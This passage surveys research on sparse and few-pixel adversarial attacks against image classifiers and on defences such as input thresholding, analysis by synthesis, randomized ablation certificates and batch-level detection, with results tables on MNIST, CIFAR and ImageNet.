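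They then compared SLIDE with EAD, a slower attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image. At an ℓ1 radius of 10, SLIDE reduced the MNIST network's accuracy from 99.4% to 13.0% on 1,000 test images, and EAD reduced it to 18.8%. Spreading each step therefore produced a fast attack that was no weaker than the slower one.

At each iteration, the attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* picks a random whole number k from a range, selects the k pixels with the steepest slopes, and moves each by the step size divided by k. For MNIST, k ranges from 5 to 20 and the step size is 0.8, so each selected pixel moves by 0.04 to 0.16. The attack skips any pixel that the step would push outside the allowed values.

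The random number helps on networks whose gradients are a poor guide to where an attack would succeed. A fixed rule can keep selecting the same unhelpful pixels, and varying it sometimes brings in others. Restarting from random points inside the ball helps for a similar reason. In the same experiments, using up to ten restarts for every attack lowered measured accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points across all the networks.

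### Projecting onto the ball and the pixel limits together

Skipping pixels at their limits prevents the stall, but an attack that projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips can still leave part of its budget unused. Suppose that, before projection, an attack on the four-pixel example with a budget of 1 raises the second pixel by 0.9 and lowers the third by 0.9. Projection shrinks both changes to 0.5. Clipping then cuts the second pixel's change to 0.3, the most it can rise. The total change is only 0.8, and it lowers the margin by 1.1.

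The ℓ1-APGD attack from *Mind the box* projects onto both limits at once, which means finding the nearest change that satisfies the ℓ1 budget and the pixel limits together. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, derive this projection as part of a more general one. Let vᵢ be the proposed change to pixel i and zᵢ the change after projection. Charging a price λ for each unit of change turns the problem into a separate one for each pixel:

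minimise ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)² + λ|zᵢ|, with zᵢ between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ.

The solution is to shrink |vᵢ| by λ, stopping at zero, and then clip the result to the pixel's limits. Raising λ never increases the total change, so bisection can find a λ that meets the budget. If λ = 0 satisfies the budget, clipping alone is enough.

In the example, the joint projection subtracts 0.2 from each proposed change, shrinking both from 0.9 to 0.7, and the pixel limit cuts the second pixel's change to 0.3. The changes then total exactly 1, and the margin falls by 1.3, the maximum for this budget. If the margin starts at 1.2, the joint projection therefore flips the label, but projecting and clipping separately doesn't.

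ℓ1-APGD also adapts its step size during the search, so it works well with few iterations. According to *Mind the box*, the stronger attack showed that earlier work had overestimated the ℓ1 robustness of its networks. The same work combines ℓ1-APGD with a version of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, in an ensemble called ℓ1-AutoAttack. Shirian and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 4. The ensemble flipped 98.5% of them and ℓ1-APGD alone flipped 96.2%.

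### Capping the change to each value

All these attacks can still make large changes to a few pixels. To test whether the attacks depend on such changes, Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 budget and also capped the change to any single pixel value. A colour pixel has three values, and the cap applies to each separately. They tested caps of 64/255, 32/255 and so on down to 2/255, which lets each value change by at most two levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

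They ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label. They tested these three attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet, which gave 18 combinations of attack and network. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

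Every combination met this standard at a cap of 32/255 or tighter, and the median cap was 8/255. These are the results for ℓ1-APGD:

| Images | Network | Success without a cap | Tightest cap that met the standard | Success under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.04% | 16/255 | 92.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.91% | 8/255 | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 97.48% | 8/255 | 93.88% |
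| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 97.38% | 2/255 | 98.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 89.03% | 4/255 | 84.99% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 63.50% | 4/255 | 67.25% |

At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success across the 18 combinations, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. Effective support, a measure of how widely an attack spreads its change, nearly tripled.

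An attack's effective support is its squared ℓ1 size divided by its squared ℓ2 size. If an attack changes t values by equal amounts, its effective support is t. If it changes one value by 0.9 and another by 0.1, its effective support is about 1.2, because nearly all of the change is in the first value.

The caps are more informative than the 97% figure, because the selection rule excluded anything below 95%. A standard of 99% would have raised the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255. Even 32/255 is only about an eighth of the full range, so most of these attacks didn't need to turn pixel values fully on or off to succeed.

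An attack that spreads the change this way still doesn't need to change the whole image. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, it can use its full budget by changing 64 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values. An ImageNet attack with a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255 needs to change 1,275 values, less than 1% of those in a standard 224×224 image.

A capped attack might look more spread out only because it used less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped change and reran the uncapped attack on the same image, with that change's ℓ1 size as the budget. For ℓ1-APGD on CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it, and the median effective support was 37 without the cap and 90 with it. The uncapped reruns succeeded on 99.29% of the images, so for most of them a concentrated change and a spread-out one of the same total size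 both flipped the label.

### Weak points in the comparison

ℓ1-APGD flipped 63.50% of images on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack missed flips that were available to it. With a cap of 4/255, the success rate was 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the rate at 32/255, so the 95% standard was too easy to meet for this network.

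Running the attack more times narrowed a similar gap on ResNet-50. After one run, ℓ1-APGD had flipped the classifications of 88.71% of 700 images without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, it had flipped 92.43% and 94.43%. The cap may have helped by keeping the search from using too much of its budget on a few values early on, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

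The SLIDE comparison has a different problem, because it changed the projection as well as the cap. Without a cap, SLIDE used its original projection onto the ℓ1 ball, but with a cap it used the joint projection. The better projection may have partly offset the drop in success caused by the cap. This doesn't affect the main ℓ1-APGD comparison in the same way, since that attack already accounts for the pixel limits without a cap.

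When Shirian and colleagues halved the budgets to 2 and 10, the tightest cap that met the standard became looser in ten of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight. Attacks with smaller budgets relied somewhat more on large changes, so these results may not hold at a budget of 1, which corresponds to a single pixel.

### Why clipping afterwards does worse

Running an ordinary ℓ1 attack and then clipping its changes to the cap worked much less well than applying the cap throughout the search. On 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD flipped 46.72% of the images after clipping and FMN-ℓ1 flipped 3.83%. Both flipped about 92% when they applied the cap throughout.

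For example, suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 0.9, and raising any of 100 blank pixels lowers the margin by the same amount. An uncapped attack can turn one pixel white, a change of 1, which brings the margin to −0.1. Clipping that change to 0.1 afterwards leaves the margin at 0.8. An attack that applies the cap from the start can raise ten pixels by 0.1 each, which again brings the margin to −0.1.

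Clipping can only remove change, whereas a capped search can move the removed part to other pixels and then recompute the gradient. Clipping probably weakens FMN-ℓ1 more than ℓ1-APGD because FMN-ℓ1 minimizes the change needed for misclassification. This leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where removing even a little of the change can undo the misclassification. ℓ1-APGD is designed to maximize the loss within its budget, so more of its change can be removed before the attack fails.

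Modas and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they clipped an ℓ1 attack's pixels to the valid range. Clipping after the search therefore underestimates how well an attack can work under a cap.

### Sparsity depends on the optimiser too

For a single step against a linear margin, the change becomes more concentrated as the norm's exponent p falls towards 1, but attacks with many steps don't follow this pattern exactly. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four sets of colour images in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026). For each network, dataset and value of p, they set the limit on the size of the change so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its original level.

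They used two measures of sparsity that depend on how unevenly an attack spreads its change across the input values. The Hoyer measure, for example, is 1 if only one value changes and 0 if all values change equally. Unlike an ℓ0 count, both measures give little weight to tiny changes.

Both measures peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1. But the result at p = 1 came from ℓ1-APGD, and those for larger p came from Auto-Frank–Wolfe (AFW), which doesn't work at p = 1. At each step, AFW finds the allowed change that would most increase a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way towards it, so it never needs to project.

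Duhme and colleagues compared ℓ1-APGD with AFW at p = 1.01, where the limits are nearly the same, to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the norm. ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks, although one sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, in conflict with the rest of the text. The number of pixels an attack changes therefore depends partly on its optimiser.

The peak at 1.3 is also hard to interpret because the averaged curves use measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each network and dataset, which can make a small difference in sparsity look large.

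Adversarial training made both optimisers' attacks less sparse. When p was near 1, attacks on some adversarially trained vision transformers changed almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that this training is especially effective against sparse attacks. But networks that are harder to attack need a larger size limit before accuracy falls to a third, and a larger limit can allow more pixels to change regardless of training. Separating these effects would require comparing attacks at the same size limit.

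The cap experiment gave more mixed results on adversarially trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks, ℓ1-APGD kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255, though its success rate without a cap was only 8.65%. On two vision transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1-APGD missed the 95% standard at every cap tested. This makes sense because ℓ∞ training makes a network better at withstanding small changes to every value, so an attacker has more to gain from large changes to a few.

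### Evidence from MNIST networks

Shirian and colleagues tested only CIFAR and ImageNet images, and their caps don't carry over directly to digits. With a cap of 2/255, an attacker couldn't spend the usual MNIST budget of 10, because changing all 784 pixels by that amount adds up to only 6.1. With a cap of 32/255, the attacker would have to change about 80 pixels, a tenth of the image, to spend the whole budget.

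Results from Tramèr and Boneh can be used to estimate how a cap on the change to each pixel would affect ℓ1 attacks on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The network classified 99.1% of the unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91.1% under attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and to 12.1% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 10.

Any ℓ1 attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 stays within the limits of the first kind of attack. Unless the ℓ∞ attacks missed many flips, this cap would therefore reduce the loss of accuracy from 87 percentage points to at most about eight. On this network, ℓ1 attacks need large changes to individual pixels.

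The network's first layer explains this. Tramèr and Boneh found that a few of its filters each have one large weight and don't respond to a pixel until its value passes about 0.3 or 0.7. Raising a blank pixel by less than 0.3 therefore has little effect. With a budget of 10, an attacker can push up to 33 blank pixels past the lower threshold. As on the other ℓ∞-trained network described earlier, the few-pixel pointwise attack did much better than the gradient-based SLIDE, reducing accuracy to 15.0% compared with 66.9%.

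The order was reversed on the ordinarily trained MNIST network, where SLIDE left 13.0% of digits correctly classified and the pointwise attack left 72.1%. SLIDE, which spreads the budget over more pixels, therefore flipped about three times as many digits. That gap probably overstates the benefit of spreading the budget, because the pointwise attack seems to have missed many few-pixel flips. Carlini and Wagner needed only 8.5 pixels on average to reach the easiest wrong label on a similarly accurate network. The accuracy figures also don't show how far SLIDE moved individual pixels. It may have turned some fully white, so small changes alone might not have been enough.

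## Training and input processing against few-pixel attacks

Training a digit classifier against ℓ∞ attacks uses images in which every pixel may have changed slightly. The usual limit on MNIST is 0.3 per pixel, so the training never includes a blank pixel that an attacker has turned white. A network can therefore withstand small changes across the whole image and still fail when a few pixels change a lot. One well-known MNIST network trained this way was easier to fool with a few pixels than an undefended one.

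### Thresholding the input

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a defender can round each one to 0 or 1 before classification. With a cutoff of 0.5, a blank pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the cutoff. But rounding does not remove the change when a single-pixel attack turns a blank pixel fully white.

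The four-pixel example, with x = (0, 0.7, 1, 0.5), shows both effects. Without rounding, the margin is 0.9, and an attacker who may move every pixel by 0.3 can bring it down to −0.075. Rounding turns the image into (0, 1, 1, 1), which has a margin of 0.425. The same attacker can now lower the margin only by switching the fourth pixel to black, which leaves a margin of 0.175 and the label unchanged. A one-pixel attack that switches the third pixel from white to black still changes the label, and it brings the margin to −0.575, compared with −0.1 without rounding.

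*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested rounding on convolutional networks. Under ℓ∞ attacks limited to 0.3, an ordinary network classified none of the digits correctly, and one with rounded input classified 64% correctly. The leading defence at the time, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, reached 88%. Rounding therefore provided much of the benefit of adversarial training, and it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits by only 0.6 percentage points.

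Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 makes single-pixel robustness easier to check. Each pixel then has only one other value, so 784 trials per image are enough to determine whether changing one pixel to any value can alter the predicted digit. But rounding also halves the ℓ1 change needed to switch a blank pixel, because raising it to 0.5 now has the same effect as raising it to 1. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 10 can therefore switch 20 blank pixels instead of 10.

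### Pixel counts on six classifiers

To measure few-pixel robustness, Schott and colleagues designed the pointwise attack, which needs only the classifier's label:

1. Turn random pixels black or white until the label is wrong.
2. Go through the changed pixels and restore each one to its original value if the label stays wrong without the change.
3. Repeat the second step until the attack can't restore any more pixels.

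A different random start can lead to a different final set, so Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times. They also tried random black and white noise without the restoring step. These are the results for the two attacks combined:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Median pixels needed to flip | Accuracy when 12 pixels may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary training | 99.1% | 9 | 19% |
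| Convolutional network, rounded input | 98.5% | 11 | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 | 34% |
| Madry network, ℓ∞ training | 98.8% | 4 | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 22 | 78% |
| ABS, rounded input | 99.0% | 36 | 82% |

(The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each digit the label of the most similar training image.)

Rounding raised the median by only two pixels. The Madry network did worst, although it had the highest accuracy in the ℓ∞ test. Schott and colleagues call this overfitting to the ℓ∞ measure. Tramèr and Boneh consider that somewhat unfair, since the network does what it was trained to do.

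The learned thresholds in the Madry network's first layer, at about 0.3 and 0.7, explain why few-pixel changes get past that layer, but not why the network is weaker against them than an undefended one. ℓ∞ training doesn't always weaken a network this much. The median digit on bcv2, almost certainly an ℓ∞-trained network, needs at least seven changed pixels. The two networks differ in design, and their training may have used different perturbation limits.

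### Classifying by reconstruction

Unlike the other classifiers in the table, ABS ("analysis by synthesis") uses ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Schott and colleagues trained each one to generate images of its digit from a short list of numbers.

To classify an image, the program searches each autoencoder for the list that generates the closest match. It tries 8,000 random lists, then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Each digit's score depends mainly on the squared pixel differences between the image and its closest match, with a penalty for unusual lists. The program labels the image with the best-scoring digit.

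The squared difference limits how much one pixel can matter. Suppose a generated image has the value g, between 0 and 1, at some pixel. If an attacker turns that pixel of the input from black to white, its contribution to the squared difference goes from g² to (1 − g)², a change of 1 − 2g. This change is between −1 and 1 whichever list the search chooses, so one pixel can narrow the gap between two digits' squared differences by at most 2. An ordinary network has no such built-in limit, because training can give a pixel large weights.

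Schott and colleagues used the squared difference to derive a guarantee against ℓ2 changes. On average, ABS provably withstands changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.69. Turning one blank pixel white is a change of length 1, so for a typical digit the guarantee doesn't cover even a single-pixel flip.

Gradients are also hard to obtain for ABS because every classification involves a search. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by running many attacks, including one designed for ABS, but the pixel counts still come from the pointwise attack and random noise. ABS also scales poorly, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

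### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to small changes everywhere can rule out robustness to one large change. Their proof uses an artificial problem with two labels, + and −. Each example has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for + and equally far below zero for −.

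A classifier can rely on the strong feature or add up the weak ones. With 784 weak features whose averages are 0.107 or −0.107, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the evidence from the weak features by shifting each by 0.214, while an attacker who can change only one feature can reverse the strong one by changing it by 2.

After the ℓ∞ attack, a + example has a strong feature that usually indicates + and weak features with the averages that belong to −. A − example after the single-feature attack follows exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two kinds apart. A classifier that correctly labels 80% of the first kind as + also wrongly labels 80% of the second kind as +. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%.

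The theorem gives the second attacker an ℓ1 budget of 2, but the attack in the proof changes only one feature, so the result also covers single-feature attacks. The theorem doesn't show that MNIST classifiers face the same conflict. Digits have no single pixel that usually reveals the label, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that results for such simple distributions may not apply to real data.

### Training against several kinds of attack

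A defender can try to avoid the conflict by training on several kinds of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh made three altered copies of each training image, using an ℓ∞, an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 attack. In one version they trained on all three copies, and in the other only on the copy with the highest loss. They tested the networks on 1,000 digits, limiting the size of the perturbation to 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

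| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks | Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks | Accuracy under the pointwise attack alone | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 91.1% | 12.1% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 0.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 0.4% | 68.0% | 89.7% | 0.4% |
| All three copies | 76.7% | 53.9% | 68.6% | 49.9% |
| Worst of three copies | 71.7% | 62.6% | 69.6% | 52.4% |

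The last column counts a digit as correct only if it survives every attack, including the ℓ2 attacks. Training against one norm gave almost no protection by that standard. Combined training protected about half the digits, but it was less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training alone, and under ℓ1 attacks than ℓ1 training alone.

The pointwise column is the closest to a few-pixel test, although its limit is an ℓ1 size of 10, not a pixel count. ℓ1 and ℓ2 training helped, and ℓ∞ training hurt badly. The differences between rows are more informative than the percentages. Schott and colleagues' ordinary network kept 19% accuracy when 12 pixels could change, compared with 72.1% here. The networks and limits differ, but much of the gap may exist because the earlier study ran the attack ten times.

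Combined training falls short partly because gradients can be misleading. Below a learned threshold, the gradient doesn't reflect the effect of crossing it, a problem called gradient masking. ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3 rarely cross the thresholds, so their gradients work well, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks need to cross them.

During training, a network can therefore lower its loss by masking the gradients the attack uses instead of becoming more robust. Both networks with combined training learned such thresholds. Under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 74.7% of the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. Under an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use gradients, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.0%, while the ℓ2-trained network kept 81.7%.

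*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes training with a single attack that combines the three norms. At each iteration, the attack tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 step, projects each result back within that norm's limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next iteration starts from that image, so the attack can switch between spreading its change across many pixels and concentrating it in a few.

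With the same three limits, a network trained this way kept 58.4% accuracy under all attacks. In the same experiments, training on the worst of three separate attacks gave 42.1%, and training on all three gave 34.9%. The first network's accuracy was 65.0% under ℓ1 attacks, close to the 70.0% of a network trained only on those attacks, and 62.7% under ℓ∞ attacks. These two accuracies add up to 127.7%, well over the 100% limit in the theorem for the artificial problem.

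The new method also produced fewer threshold filters and was less sensitive to training settings. It exceeded 50% accuracy under a reduced set of attacks in about 40% of the settings tried, whereas training on the worst of three attacks exceeded 40% accuracy in only 10% of settings. The new method's accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.3%, slightly below the 99.3% of the network trained only on ℓ1 attacks.

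An ℓ1 budget of 10 includes every ten-pixel change, but the 65.0% isn't a guarantee because the attacks used to measure it may have missed some changes that flip the classifier's prediction.

### Classifying from random subsets of pixels

A classifier can limit the influence of a few pixels by hiding most of the image. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, trained a network to recognise digits from k randomly chosen pixels. To classify an image, the program runs the network on many random selections of k pixels and returns the most common prediction.

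Each visible pixel enters the network as two numbers, its value s and 1 − s, so that the network can distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a hidden pixel becomes (0, 0).

The proof of robustness doesn't depend on how the network works. Suppose an attacker changes t pixels. If a random selection misses all of them, the original and altered images look identical to the network, and the vote is the same. The share of votes for any digit can therefore change by at most the probability that a selection includes at least one changed pixel:

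Δ = 1 − C(784 − t, k) / C(784, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the winning digit has a share of more than 0.5 + Δ, it keeps a majority after any change to t pixels.

With k = 45, one changed pixel appears in 45 of every 784 selections on average, so Δ is 5.7%. If the winning digit gets more than 55.7% of the votes, no single-pixel attack can change the prediction, whatever grey level the attacker chooses. For eight pixels, Δ is 37.8%, so the winning digit needs more than 87.8% of the votes. For 12 or more pixels, Δ exceeds 50%, so with this k even a unanimous vote can't guarantee robustness.

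A smaller k gives attackers less influence but makes the digits harder to recognise. With k = 5, changing eight pixels can affect only about 5% of the votes, but the classifier's accuracy is about 32%. With k = 45, accuracy is about 97%, and Levine and Feizi could guarantee that more than half of the test digits withstand any change of up to eight pixels. At this accuracy, the classifier misclassifies about 300 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with about 90 for the ordinary convolutional networks.

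The program estimates the vote shares from a sample, so each guarantee has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong. Levine and Feizi report that a concurrent method based on random noise guaranteed the median MNIST digit against changes to no more than four pixels.

A guarantee at eight pixels means that changing the classifier's answer takes at least nine, the median number that the pointwise attack needed on Schott and colleagues' ordinary network. For a typical digit, the voting classifier is therefore proven to be as robust as the ordinary network appeared to be under attack. In attack experiments, the median digit on the voting classifier withstood changes of up to 31 pixels. Levine and Feizi compare this with 22 for the previous best defence, which is the figure for ABS without rounded input. ABS with rounded input had a median of 36.

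### MNIST robustness by 2026

The medians of 22, 31 and 36 come from 2018 and 2019, before stronger few-pixel attacks such as σ-zero, so they may overstate how robust those classifiers are. Better attacks can't weaken Levine and Feizi's guarantee, because the proof covers every change of the permitted size.

FocusBranch's 2026 proofs for bcv2 apply to the original network and don't require a vote, but they cover at most six pixels, while the 2019 guarantee covers eight.

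Training directly against few-pixel attacks hasn't clearly solved the problem either. The 2015 retrained model was never tested against new one-pixel attacks, and Deng and colleagues' few-pixel training barely changed the number of known flips. None of these results shows that an MNIST classifier can keep 99% accuracy when an attacker may change any five pixels.

### Detecting altered images in batches

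A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect attacks. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. The test gives one answer for the whole batch and doesn't identify which images an attacker altered.

The test computes two statistics from the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer. The first compares how widely these outputs spread in the two sets. The second measures how the outputs vary when the test adds random noise to each image several times. The test combines the two statistics and compares the result with values from randomly shuffled versions of the two sets. A batch triggers an alarm if its value is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below about 5%.

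On CIFAR-10, the test detected every batch of ten altered images when the attack could change each value by up to 4/255. When the attacker also tried to keep its statistic low, the test detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20.

Clean images in the batch make detection harder. The test detected 90.0% of 50-image batches when 20 images were altered and 35.0% when 10 were. The spread statistic alone detected 77.8% in the second case, so combining the statistics doesn't always help.

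This is a serious limitation against single-pixel attacks. By the verifier counts, about 1% to 5% of digits are exposed, so an ordinary batch of 50 would contain no more than two or three that one pixel can flip. An attacker may need only one wrong label, and even altering all of the exposed digits would change a much smaller share of the batch than the 20% at which detection had already fallen to 35.0%.

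Zhou and colleagues also ran ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks, but their datasets contain photographs and videos, not digits. An MNIST test would need a carefully chosen reference set, because the method can respond to harmless differences as well as attacks. For example, with a reference set of Census employees' neat digits, it might flag unaltered digits written by students.
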